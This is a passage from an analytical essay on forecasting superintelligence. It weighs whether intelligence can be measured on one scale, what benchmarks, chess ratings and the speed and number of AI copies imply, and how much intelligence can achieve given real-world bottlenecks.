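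Machines as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut us, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. Kelly also predicts the same of artificial minds, because engineers have to make trade-offs and a general-purpose mind can't match specialised ones. This part of the argument looks weaker than it did in 2017. According to Epoch AI, language models trained only to predict the next word of web text overtook many of the specialised systems that had dominated language tasks.

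The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, makes the narrower complaint that the equations for the growth of intelligence in Bostrom's book treat it as a quantity with a definite value. Davis expects Bostrom to call this a simplification, but thinks the conclusion that AI will move quickly past the human level depends on it. He argues that we can measure a machine's speed and memory without knowing how either is related to intelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) replies in *Davis on AI capability and motivation* that Davis attributes stronger claims to Bostrom than Bostrom makes, including that intelligence could be infinite. That correction is fair, but it doesn't provide a unit for measuring intelligence.

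In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the fullest recent case against treating intelligence as one quantity. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. A mind is more general if it can achieve a wider range of goals in a wider range of environments. Reducing this to one number requires listing the goals and environments and weighting each one. They argue that every such choice is arbitrary, and that for any model that gives a system a score of, say, 3.56, an equally plausible model gives it a very different score. The Legg–Hutter measure has the same problem, because changing the programming language it uses can give a system a very different score.

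Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human thinking "familiar intelligence" and AI "strange intelligence". A strange intelligence combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make, sometimes within a single subject. Their example is image classifiers, which can be fooled by changes to a picture that no person would notice. Later experiments suggested that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the image that people can't see, though critics had taken the errors as proof that the programs understood nothing. Optical illusions fool people too, and we don't take that as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

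A silly mistake is therefore weak evidence that a system is unintelligent, and a high IQ score is weak evidence that it is generally capable. IQ tests are useful in people because performance on their puzzles correlates with other abilities, which may not be true in a machine. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also expect some human strengths to last for as long as our architecture differs from AI's. A machine with extraordinary strengths and some lasting weaknesses seems much more likely to them than one that outperforms us at virtually everything.

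### Easy questions that strong models miss

Google researchers tested for this unevenness, known in the field as jaggedness, by writing 544 questions that most people would find easy (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). In one, the model must look at a photograph of coffee mugs and count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in families of four close variants, so the researchers could see whether a model that solved one would solve the others.

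The best five of 18 models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family. Part of that drop would occur even if errors were random, because a model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. But the errors were concentrated in visual perception, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving the models longer to reason helped much less there than it did on text.

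Kelly and colleagues deliberately looked for weaknesses, keeping a question only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong at least once in four tries and the failure would strike people as absurd. The exam therefore shows that such failures exist but reveals little about how common they are in ordinary use. The failures may also be temporary. In *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, Google reports significant progress on the questions over six months and asks the public to send in new ones that models still get wrong.

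Jaggedness also appears in judgment. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. He calls this very high intelligence with very low wisdom. A user who sets a task carefully can benefit from the model's intelligence without suffering much from its poor judgment.

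This is consistent with the finding of a general factor in AI scores, because that factor describes how models differ from one another. If every model is bad at reading neon signs, the weakness hardly affects their ranking, just as a language ability that all humans share hardly affects how humans rank. Models could differ almost entirely along one scale and still have a mix of strengths and weaknesses that no human has.

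### Why a large gap doesn't need a single scale

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that intelligence isn't one number. But in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that this is no reason to expect AI to stop close to the human range, since it didn't prevent a gap between humans and chimpanzees.

This reply is right about ranking. If a machine beats a person at every task, it ranks higher however the tasks are weighted. If it loses at one task in a thousand, only a very odd set of weights would put the person first. A machine could therefore be superintelligent even if intelligence can't be measured on a single scale. Kelly's objection is strongest for minds with very different strengths and no clear winner, which fairly describes people and AI models over the last few years.

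But the reply doesn't give a way to measure distance. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that nobody knows how to space the points on any of the usual scales. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test isn't 50% better at maths than someone who scores 4. The gaps between IQ scores, or between scores on an index such as Epoch AI's, depend on the assumptions of the statistical model, so going from an IQ of 85 to 100 may not be the same increase in ability as going from 115 to 130.

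That matters for the chimpanzee comparison, because "as far above us as we are above chimpanzees" is a claim about distance. It also matters for predictions that intelligence will grow exponentially, because an exponential curve needs a meaningful unit on its vertical axis. The chimpanzee comparison makes better sense as a claim about particular abilities. For example, people can investigate whether a machine understands something that no human can learn without scoring anyone's intelligence.

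### From the village idiot to Einstein

Yudkowsky has nevertheless drawn intelligence as a single line, to argue that humans span little of it. In *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, he writes that in everyday life the scale of intelligence seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein. His diagram puts a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left-hand end, with the last two almost touching and the line continuing far to the right. He argues that a chimpanzee couldn't tell the two men apart, that both had a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and that at most "engine tweaks" separated their brains.

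The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky put this down to a cultural gap, since he had grown up on science fiction about minds the size of planets. (He admits that arguing from such stories is a fallacy.)

If the human range is as tiny as the diagram suggests, AI should take a long time to reach the village idiot and then pass Einstein almost at once. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, published by the research group AI Impacts, Katja Grace (2015) accepts that human brains are very similar but argues that this forecast doesn't follow, because the smartest people may have better copies of the same design.

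Grace imagines a yard of rocket cars that look alike, though some go hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move because of faults such as a broken fuel tank. A mechanic might fix one of the slow cars in an afternoon, because nearly all the design work has already been done. An inventor whose own first car goes two miles an hour shouldn't expect to catch up with the fast ones that quickly. Grace adds that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, yet AI's long-standing ability to match the dead was no evidence that it would soon overtake the living.

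Biology also gives a reason to expect a wide range of ability among brains with the same basic design. Harmful mutations keep appearing as natural selection removes older ones, so some people would carry more of them than others, however hard it was to improve on the design itself. If much of the variation in human intelligence comes from such mutations, the size of that variation tells us very little about how quickly engineers will move AI from the bottom of the human range to the top.

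Davis agrees that the difference in intelligence between Einstein and the village idiot is tiny compared with the difference between a man and a mouse. But because minds like Einstein's are rare, we know less about what made him exceptional than about the thinking that everybody does. AI might therefore take longer to get from the village idiot's level to Einstein's than the small difference suggests.

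Grace's objection shows that rapid progress doesn't follow from the similarity of brains, but it doesn't show that progress will be slow. When a commenter asked whether computers might quickly become better copies of a single design, Grace replied that the best AI at any time is already the best anyone has managed to design. Since then, developers have gained a great deal by training broadly similar networks with far more computing power, which is closer to building a better copy than the rocket-car story suggests.

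### How long machines took to cross the human range

The history of AI is a more direct test than anatomy. By 1959 Arthur Samuel had a program that played draughts better than he did, and 35 years later, in 1994, Chinook won the world title. Chess programs first beat novices in the 1950s, and about four decades later, in 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A Go program first beat a complete beginner in 1968, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 48 years later.

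Progress was much faster on other tasks. In the ImageNet contest, programs had to sort photographs into a thousand categories. A person with a little practice mislabelled about 12% of the pictures, and a well-practised person about 5%. Programs beat the first error rate in 2013 and the second in 2015.

The slow cases count against the idea that AI must cross the human range almost instantly. But how long the crossing takes depends on the pace of research as well as the width of the range. Vinding points out that hardware became about a million times more powerful while chess programs went from novice to champion. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computing power of the largest AI training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. At that rate, a millionfold increase takes ten years instead of forty, even before counting better algorithms. The same range of ability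 could therefore look narrower today than it did in 1970, because AI would cross it in less time.

### What chess ratings show

Vinding uses chess to argue that the human range is wide in itself. Elo ratings predict chess results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated *d* points below an opponent has an expected score per game of 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)), where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. Equal players each expect 0.5, and a player 400 points behind expects about 0.09.

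An early beginner has a rating of about 300, a novice about 800 and an expert 2000 to 2199. Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2882 is the highest rating any human has had. Vinding cites estimates that the best possible machine would be rated around 3600, roughly 700 points above Carlsen. For a 700-point gap, the formula gives the weaker player an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^1.75), or about 1.7%, so Carlsen could expect about 17 points in a thousand games against the machine, perhaps from 34 draws. The gap between Carlsen and an early beginner is much larger, at nearly 2,600 points, and the beginner could expect about one point in three million games against him.

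On these figures, most of the line lies below Carlsen, the reverse of Yudkowsky's diagram. But the ceiling of 3600 now looks too low. Some rating lists for chess programs put versions of Stockfish, one of the strongest programs, above it. These ratings come from games between programs, so they aren't strictly comparable with Carlsen's, but if 3600 were perfect play, a program that is still improving shouldn't be able to reach it. Vinding's conclusion doesn't depend on the exact number, because perfect play would have to be rated about 5460 for the distance above Carlsen to equal the distance between Carlsen and a beginner.

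The result may not tell us much about other subjects. Most experts believe that two perfect chess players would always draw, so once a player makes few serious mistakes, a better opponent has little left to exploit, however much more it understands. A bright child can already play noughts and crosses as well as any superintelligence could. Science and engineering have no known equivalent of a forced draw, so the best humans might be much further from the limit there. An Elo rating also measures the chance of beating an opponent rather than an amount of ability. Vinding himself says that chess is only one limited example, but it works well enough as a counterexample to the claim that the human range is narrow at every task.

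### Language models since 2025

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test than a board game. Its questions, mostly at graduate level or above, come from experts in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. When the exam came out in early 2025, OpenAI's language models GPT-4o and o1 scored 2.7% and 8%. By February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 had reached 48.4%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

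The starting score of 8% was artificially low. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) explains that the organisers tried every question on leading models and rejected those that a model could answer. Scores on an exam built this way will rise quickly with almost any progress. Fable 5.2 also had tools, which the models of early 2025 did not. The rise from 8% to 74.2% therefore overstates how much the models themselves improved, though these two factors probably don't account for most of it.

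The human range on this exam depends on which humans take it. Experts score about 90% in their own fields, so Fable 5.2 was still behind them in November. But nobody is an expert in every field. If a physicist's own subject made up 5% of the questions, and the physicist got 90% of those right and almost none of the rest, the total would be about 4.5%. By that reckoning, o1 had already overtaken the physicist in early 2025 with a score of 8%.

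## What could minds like ours do if they ran faster and in greater numbers?

A machine could outdo us without having any ideas that are beyond us. On the general-capacity view, it might have roughly the mind of a good scientist and still achieve far more, because it would run faster and in many copies. Bostrom calls these advantages speed and collective superintelligence. Forecasters can at least make some calculations using speed and the number of copies, which can be measured even though intelligence has no agreed unit.

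### How fast machines think now

Bostrom gets his ten-million-fold speed advantage for machine components by comparing a two-gigahertz processor, which completes two billion cycles a second, with a neuron, which can fire about 200 times a second at most. He gets his two-million-fold advantage for communication by comparing light, which travels at 300 million metres a second, with nerve signals, which travel at up to 120 metres a second.

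These ratios compare components, and a mind with faster components may need many more steps for each thought. Figures in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) give a better idea of how fast current systems work. About 10,000 agents (copies of a model that carry out a long task by themselves) produced about 130 billion tokens (fragments of words) in 88 hours. If they all ran the whole time, each produced about 41 tokens a second, or roughly 31 English words. A person speaks two or three words a second, so the agents were about twelve times as fast as speech, or somewhat faster if many of them joined late.

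Thought is harder to time than speech. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that people think and act at about 10 bits per second, the same rate they calculate for a typist who writes two words a second. By that measure, an AI agent writing 31 words a second is about fifteen times as fast as a person. The comparison is crude because some of our thinking never becomes words and much of what a model writes is padding.

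Fifteen is far less than ten million. At 41 tokens a second, each token takes about 24 milliseconds, long enough for a neuron to fire five times. A two-gigahertz processor completes nearly 50 million cycles in that time, but a large model needs many billions of multiplications to produce one token.

The speed of writing also seems to have changed little in two years. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* in 2024 that models took perhaps 20 seconds to write a page, or about 25 words a second if the page has 500 words. He explained that larger models had slowed writing by roughly as much as better chips had sped it up. If that is still true, little of the progress since 2024 has come from faster thinking. Models remain far from the ten thousand times human speed of Bostrom's hypothetical mind, except in reading. Genewein and colleagues note that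 models can already read several books in seconds.

### Vinge's fast dog

In Vinge's example, a dog gains no human insight however fast its mind runs, which suggests that speed alone may not be worth much. A thousandfold speed-up would fit a thousand years of a dog's life into one of ours, but the dog would presumably only become very experienced at what dogs already do.

The usual reply is that humans, unlike dogs, accumulate knowledge. Chimpanzees have had as much time as we have since our species appeared about 300,000 years ago, but they have not built computers. If the first human societies had run a thousand times faster, and their surroundings had sped up equally, they would have gone from stone tools to computers in 300 years. Extra time helps minds more if they can build on what they learned earlier.

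But the societies that did this had a supply of new people. Vinge thought that a human-like mind running a million times faster than ours would probably "burn out in a few weeks of outside time". Three weeks at that speed would be about 58,000 years of experience. He also argued that after a few thousand years, a mind whose capacity never grew would resemble a repeating tape loop more than a person. At ten thousand times human speed, a mind would live through three thousand years in less than four months.

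A digital mind could get around this in ways that Vinge's prisoner could not. Its operators could periodically start a fresh copy and give it the notes of its predecessors, much as each generation of scientists starts with a library. The successive copies would then be more like a fast tradition than a single fast mind. This does not settle whether there are insights that human traditions would never reach, however much time they had, just as more time does little for the dog.

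### When only the thinking gets faster

Most projects involve more than thought. Researchers wait for cells to grow, for parts to arrive and for other people to answer. If a fraction *p* of a project is thought, and thought becomes *s* times as fast, the project as a whole runs

1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about adding processors to a computer. The first part of the denominator is the time that doesn't shrink, and the second is the thinking time after the speed-up.

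If a ten-year project is 80% thought, speeding up thought a hundredfold reduces the eight years of thinking to about a month. The other two years remain, so the project takes 2.08 years and runs 4.8 times as fast. Even infinitely fast thought would only make it five times as fast.

| Share of the project that is thought | Thought 10 times as fast | 100 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
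| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 99 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |

Once thinking is ten times as fast, further speed makes little difference in the first two rows but a huge difference in the last. Pure mathematics nearly belongs in the last row, which is one reason to be careful about inferring the pace of biology or engineering from the mathematical results of 2026.

The formula treats *p* as fixed, which is probably too pessimistic. A mind with plenty of time to think could plan its experiments better, or replace some of them with calculations. In the ten-year example, halving the two years of waiting would make the project 9.3 times as fast, a bigger gain than any further increase in thinking speed could bring. Amodei similarly expects the outside world to limit intelligence heavily at first, and intelligence to find ways around many of the obstacles over time, though never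 around physical laws.

### A country of geniuses in a datacenter

Amodei's best-known image, the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" from his 2024 essay, combines speed and numbers. He imagines a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work on its own for days or weeks. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some groups trained as specialists.

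In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei enlarges his imagined country to 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist, who take ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. In the same passage, he describes AI systems as working hundreds of times faster than humans, so the factor of ten seems to be a cautious allowance for everything else that slows them down. In *'Country of geniuses in a data center'*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Amodei expects computing clusters to be large enough to run millions of such copies by about 2027.

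The image includes a modest improvement in quality, but most of the advantage comes from speed and numbers. A commenter in the forum thread *dario amodei machines of loving grace* objects that Amodei seems to assume five to ten years with a million AIs that are a bit smarter than the smartest people and perhaps a hundred times faster. The commenter sees no argument that progress would stop there. Amodei's essay answers in a footnote that AI will probably build better AI, but with less effect than people imagine, because intelligence has decreasing marginal returns. That is a reason to expect less change in the outside world, but it gives little reason to expect the minds themselves to stay near the human level.

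A human country of 50 million geniuses would also lack several things that a digital one would have. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital minds, all of which grow with computing power:

- They take in information and produce output at very high rates.
- More computing power can speed up their internal processing, by making each chain of steps faster or by running more chains side by side.
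- Their working memory can be far larger than ours, and they can memorise large parts of the internet.
- They can move from one computer to another, possibly while running.
- Operators can copy them exactly, including everything they have learned.
- They can share experience directly.

Exact copying may matter most. Training a human surgeon takes more than a decade, and training the next one takes just as long. Once a digital specialist exists, its owner can make a hundred thousand copies within hours and switch them off when the work is done. If the copies have the same structure, developers can also average the adjustments that each copy's experience would make to its network and apply the result to all of them, so that every copy learns from what any of them did. Genewein and colleagues caution that watching a recording of somebody else's decisions doesn't always teach what making them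 would.

They also discuss an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that high bandwidth could be a handicap. People can communicate only a small fraction of what they think, so they have to compress it into models and abstractions, which also help them understand the world. Minds that can send one another everything may never need to compress it. Models trained on human writing seem to pick up our abstractions, so the handicap may not be serious for them, but it could be for a population that learned mostly from its own shared experience.

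### What an extra copy is worth

Doubling the number of researchers rarely doubles the progress. Some of them duplicate one another's work, and others spend their time keeping everybody informed. A simple way to allow for this is to suppose that

progress is proportional to *s* × *N*^λ

where *s* is speed, *N* is the number of copies, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Economists have used a similar exponent in models of research since the 1990s. If λ is 1, every copy adds as much as the one before. If it is 0, extra copies add nothing.

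If λ is 0.5, progress grows with the square root of the number of copies, so a million copies at normal human speed make progress 1,000 times as fast as one person. Ten thousand copies at a hundred times human speed do the same total amount of thinking but make progress 100 × 100, or 10,000, times as fast. They are ten times as productive as the larger group because fewer minds need less coordination. The formula assumes that progress rises in proportion to speed, so it applies only to the part of a project that consists of thinking.

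*Superintelligence 5* suggests that a speed intelligence could do anything a comparable collective could do, and at least as well. A collective might still have an advantage because it brings together people with different knowledge and approaches. The paper's answer is that one fast mind could also try different approaches at different times. This is true in principle, but people who have worked on a problem in one way for years often find it difficult to start again in another.

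The value of λ makes an enormous difference to Amodei's country. With 50 million minds at ten times human speed, the formula gives these results:

| λ | Worth, compared with one such mind at human speed |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | about 840 |
| 0.5 | about 71,000 |
| 0.75 | about 5.9 million |
| 1 | 500 million |

The world already has many researchers, so one mind is a strange baseline. UNESCO counted the equivalent of nearly nine million working full time in 2018. Amodei's country would have between five and six times as many, which at λ = 0.5 would multiply the rate of progress by about 2.4. Running ten times faster would bring the total to about 24 times the present rate, so most of the gain in this example would come from speed. This figure leaves out any difference in ability and any waiting for experiments. The increase would still be extraordinary, but much smaller than the phrase "50 million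 geniuses" suggests.

Exact copies of a mind tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes, more so than human researchers do. Suppose *N* copies each estimate some quantity, and their errors have a correlation of *r*. Averaging their answers is then only as accurate as averaging *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) independent ones. If *r* is 0.1, the average from ten thousand copies is about as accurate as the average from ten independent minds, and using a million copies barely improves it. Developers can reduce the correlation by giving copies different instructions, training or starting points, but they then give up some of the benefits of exact copying.

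### What human science and teams of agents suggest about λ

At first sight, the history of science suggests that λ is close to zero. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* compared four lists of significant advances and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of a thousand to ten thousand between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists rose by about the same factor, so the total number of advances hardly changed. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, 2020) reported a similar pattern for computer chips. Maintaining the regular doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

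Neither finding measures λ, because the problems also changed. Another commenter, a physicist, described how this happened with graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick. The early experiment that won a Nobel Prize involved making some graphene, attaching a few wires and taking measurements. Some years later, a publishable experiment meant stacking two perfect sheets with an insulating layer between them, placing wires at exact points and then destroying the material underneath. If problems get harder as researchers solve the easy ones, science could need 18 times as many people to keep progressing at the same rate, even with λ at 1. Hardly anyone believes we could cut science back to its size in 1700 and lose nothing, but the same commenter argues that we could if the number of researchers made no difference.

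Direct signs of duplication are easier to interpret. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and the telephone. In each case, a better-coordinated world could have spent the duplicated effort on something else, so λ must be below 1. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans (2019) found another drawback of size in a study of more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. Small teams tended to disrupt their fields with new ideas, while large teams tended to develop existing ones.

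Amodei is more optimistic about biology. He thinks that many of its most important discoveries don't depend on one another, so people could pursue them in parallel. With many more talented researchers, he thinks, the rate of discovery could rise tenfold or more. He gives the example of CRISPR, a gene-editing technique that comes from a natural system biologists had known about since the 1980s. It took another 25 years for anyone to realise they could use it for general gene editing. But he also observes that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which he takes as a sign of skill. If so, the gains would depend on how good the added researchers were, and a million average ones might not help much.

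Unlike historians, experimenters can directly vary how many AI agents work on a problem. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that a system in which one Claude model directed several others scored 90% higher than a single agent on an internal research test. It also said that such systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent uses about four times as many. Using nearly four times the tokens for nearly twice the score would correspond to a λ of about 0.5, but it would be unwise to rely on this estimate because a test score doesn't measure the amount of progress.

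A larger comparison by researchers at Google and elsewhere, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), suggests that no single λ exists. They tested 180 combinations of models, tasks and ways of organising agents. On financial analysis, which agents could divide among themselves, a team with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On planning tasks in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39–70% worse than a single agent. All had the same token budget, so coordination left fewer tokens for the problem itself. These teams had only a handful of members, so we can't infer from the results what would happen with thousands.

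### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026, OpenAI ran thousands of agents on a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody had known whether a smooth flow could break down and reach infinite speed in a finite time. The agents proved that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Their solution is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches out as it speeds up.

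OpenAI first assigned the four official versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to different groups of agents. Two versions asked for a proof that flows stay smooth and two for a disproof. Other groups worked on the remaining Millennium Prize problems and on some easier questions. Nearly 100 agents surprised the researchers by settling one of the easier questions in about 50 hours. It concerned the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. The researchers then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution, and replaced the model with a better-trained version when one became available. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later had another AI system collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them on. The winning group had on the order of 10,000 agents and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.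 Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took a further 17 hours to turn the proof into code that a computer could check.

Each agent wrote at twelve times the speed of speech, so in those 88 hours it produced as many words as a person would say in 26 forty-hour weeks. Measured by words alone, the effort was like 10,000 people working for half a year, or 5,000 years of work. That is a lot for one theorem, but only a fortieth of the 200,000 years of expert work that a superintelligence must beat under DeepMind's definition. The agents also rarely messaged one another, sending 2.7 million messages in total, or about 270 each, which is one for every 36,000 words they wrote.

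The number of agents probably helped, but we can't tell how much, because OpenAI changed several other things during the run and has not reported what 100 or 1,000 agents would have achieved on the same problem. The Navier–Stokes effort used about 176 times as many agent-hours as the Euler one, but we can't calculate λ from that, because the problems differ and the larger group started with the smaller group's answer.

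Finding the right approach did not take 10,000 minds. According to Scientific American, OpenAI's proof follows a method similar to the one that Alpöge, who later announced the Riemann proof, had been using with another mathematician, Tristan Buckmaster. Buckmaster accused OpenAI of adopting the method after hearing of the pair's progress, which OpenAI denies. Either way, two people had already thought the approach promising, and the agents' advantage was that they carried it through in less than four days.

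### One agent on each of four thousand problems

A month later OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, covering 372 groups of related results, that it had produced in nearly the opposite way. The company had given a model about 4,000 open problems, in most cases with a single prompt. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model was presumably the one behind the Navier–Stokes proof, and the results include 90 of the 500 most important open problems on one published list.

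| | Agents | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | About 10,000 | 88 hours | One Millennium Prize problem |
| Euler, with no outside force | Nearly 100 | About 50 hours | One major problem |
| Most of the 722 manuscripts | One per paper | About 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing for each result | 372 groups of results from about 4,000 problems |

The costs differ even more than the times. OpenAI's executives put the cost of the Navier–Stokes solution in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). OpenAI had reported in an earlier release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, that an internal version of Astra solved ten long-open problems with about $2,000 worth of tokens in total. The Millennium problem therefore cost thousands of times as much as each of those ten did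 on average.

The manuscripts OpenAI released are strong evidence that a single copy of a good enough model can do what whole communities of mathematicians had not. Michael Douglas, a mathematician at Harvard, ranks the release above the Navier–Stokes solution, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If he is right, the 10,000 agents that produced that solution achieved the less important result. The quality of the model seems to have mattered more than the number of copies, which would weaken the case for expecting machines to surpass us mainly by being numerous.

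More copies did help when they worked on separate problems, because they had nothing to coordinate and λ was close to 1. Twice as many copies could have tried 8,000 problems and, if those were no harder, solved about twice as many. No human mathematician could have attempted 4,000 problems in dozens of specialities, and no institution could have assigned an equally able expert to each. So a forecaster needs at least two values of λ, one for many separate problems and a lower one for a single problem that all the copies work on together.

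Checking the answers then becomes the bottleneck. About 42% of the main results came with computer-checkable proofs, according to Infobae, and people had to examine the rest. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error within a day and revised 14 others. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. When a result takes three hours to find and three months to check, *p* is very small, so a faster model would hardly speed up the project, though software that checks every proof would.

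### When quantity turns into quality

Many attempts at a problem can look like talent. Suppose a mind has a probability *q* of solving a problem on each independent try and can recognise a correct solution. Its chance of success after *N* tries is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*. A mathematician with one chance in a thousand would almost certainly fail on a single try. If ten thousand such mathematicians each tried once, the chance that at least one would succeed is more than 99.99%, and someone who saw only the proof would think it was the work of a genius.

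If *q* is zero, as with Vinge's dog, the formula gives zero for any number of tries. Some problems fall between the dog's case and the mathematician's, with *q* above zero but so small that no realistic number of copies would be enough. Whether a problem is like that depends a good deal on whether people or machines can recognise partial progress.

Suppose a proof needs five ideas, and an agent has a one-in-a-hundred chance per try of hitting on each. If agents can recognize a good idea when they have one, they can look for the ideas one at a time and share what they find, which takes about 500 tries in all. If no idea looks useful until all five are in place, an agent has to hit on all five at once, which takes about 100⁵, or ten billion, tries. Ten thousand agents would need to make a million tries each. Quantity is therefore an excellent substitute for quality when agents can solve a problem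 piece by piece, but a hopeless one when they can't. Bostrom reserves problems of the second kind for quality superintelligence.

The Navier–Stokes effort looks much more like the first case. Solving the Euler problem was a recognisable step towards solving the larger one, and the researchers could collect promising ideas from each group before anyone had a proof. Chess, programming and most engineering also provide many signs of progress along the way. Work towards a new scientific concept may provide very few, as Copernicus's did.

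If the copies were connected closely enough, their numbers might also produce a qualitatively better intelligence. A human brain can do physics even though none of its 86 billion neurons understands anything. Bostrom allows that a collective could become so well integrated that it would make more sense to call it a single mind. The direct sharing of experience that Genewein and colleagues describe would be a step in that direction. OpenAI's agents were far from that level of integration; they worked mostly separately, with one message for every 36,000 words.

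Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, thinks that counting solved problems overlooks what mathematicians want, which is new understanding. In *Slopocalypse*, he argues that they reward one another for solving such problems because a solution is usually a sign of that understanding. On that view, OpenAI produced hundreds of solutions without much new understanding. The complaint is partly about how badly OpenAI organised and explained the papers, which better writing would fix. But it is also a fair reason not to treat 372 groups of results as 372 units of progress in the formula above.

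It is already possible to test directly whether greater numbers can make up for lower quality. Andrew Sutherland of MIT has asked OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve when one copy worked from one prompt. OpenAI could give these problems to groups of 100 and then 10,000 copies of the same model, without human steering or a change of model along the way. The number solved at each size would be the first real measurement of how much extra copies help on hard problems.

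## How much does greater intelligence achieve in the world?

A mathematician needs little besides thought to prove a theorem, but curing a disease also takes laboratories, patients, money and official permission. Any forecast of what superintelligence would do therefore needs an assumption about returns to intelligence, meaning how much more a mind achieves in the world for a given gain in intelligence. A forecaster who fully accepts the chimpanzee comparison could still expect slow change, believing that something other than a shortage of thought delays most of what we want, while one who expects only slightly better minds could still predict an upheaval.

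### What intelligence has to wait for

Amodei borrows the economists' idea of marginal returns. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. He asks what would run short in the same way if intelligence became plentiful, and suggests five things:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow no faster for a cleverer experimenter, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
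- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too few measurements to choose between them. A superintelligence might do little better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that nobody can predict them far ahead.
- People impose constraints through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has reduced the benefits of nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.
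- Physical laws are absolute. Nothing travels faster than light, and "pudding does not unstir".

Among the constraints Amodei lists, the human ones are unusual because a machine could ignore some of them. He assumes an AI that wouldn't want to break laws or hurt people, so his list is less reassuring about an AI that would.

How much a shortage matters depends on whether intelligence can replace what is missing. Let *I* be the amount of intelligence and *K* the amount of everything else, with both starting at 1. If each is useless without the other, like pilots and planes, output might follow the formula 2*KI*/(*K* + *I*). Raising *I* a hundredfold while *K* stays at 1 then raises output from 1 to 1.98, and no further increase in *I* can raise it above 2. If intelligence can partly replace the other things, output might instead follow ((√*K* + √*I*)/2)². The same increase in *I* then raises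 output to about 30, and output has no upper limit. Economists use both kinds of formula, but nobody knows which better describes science as a whole.

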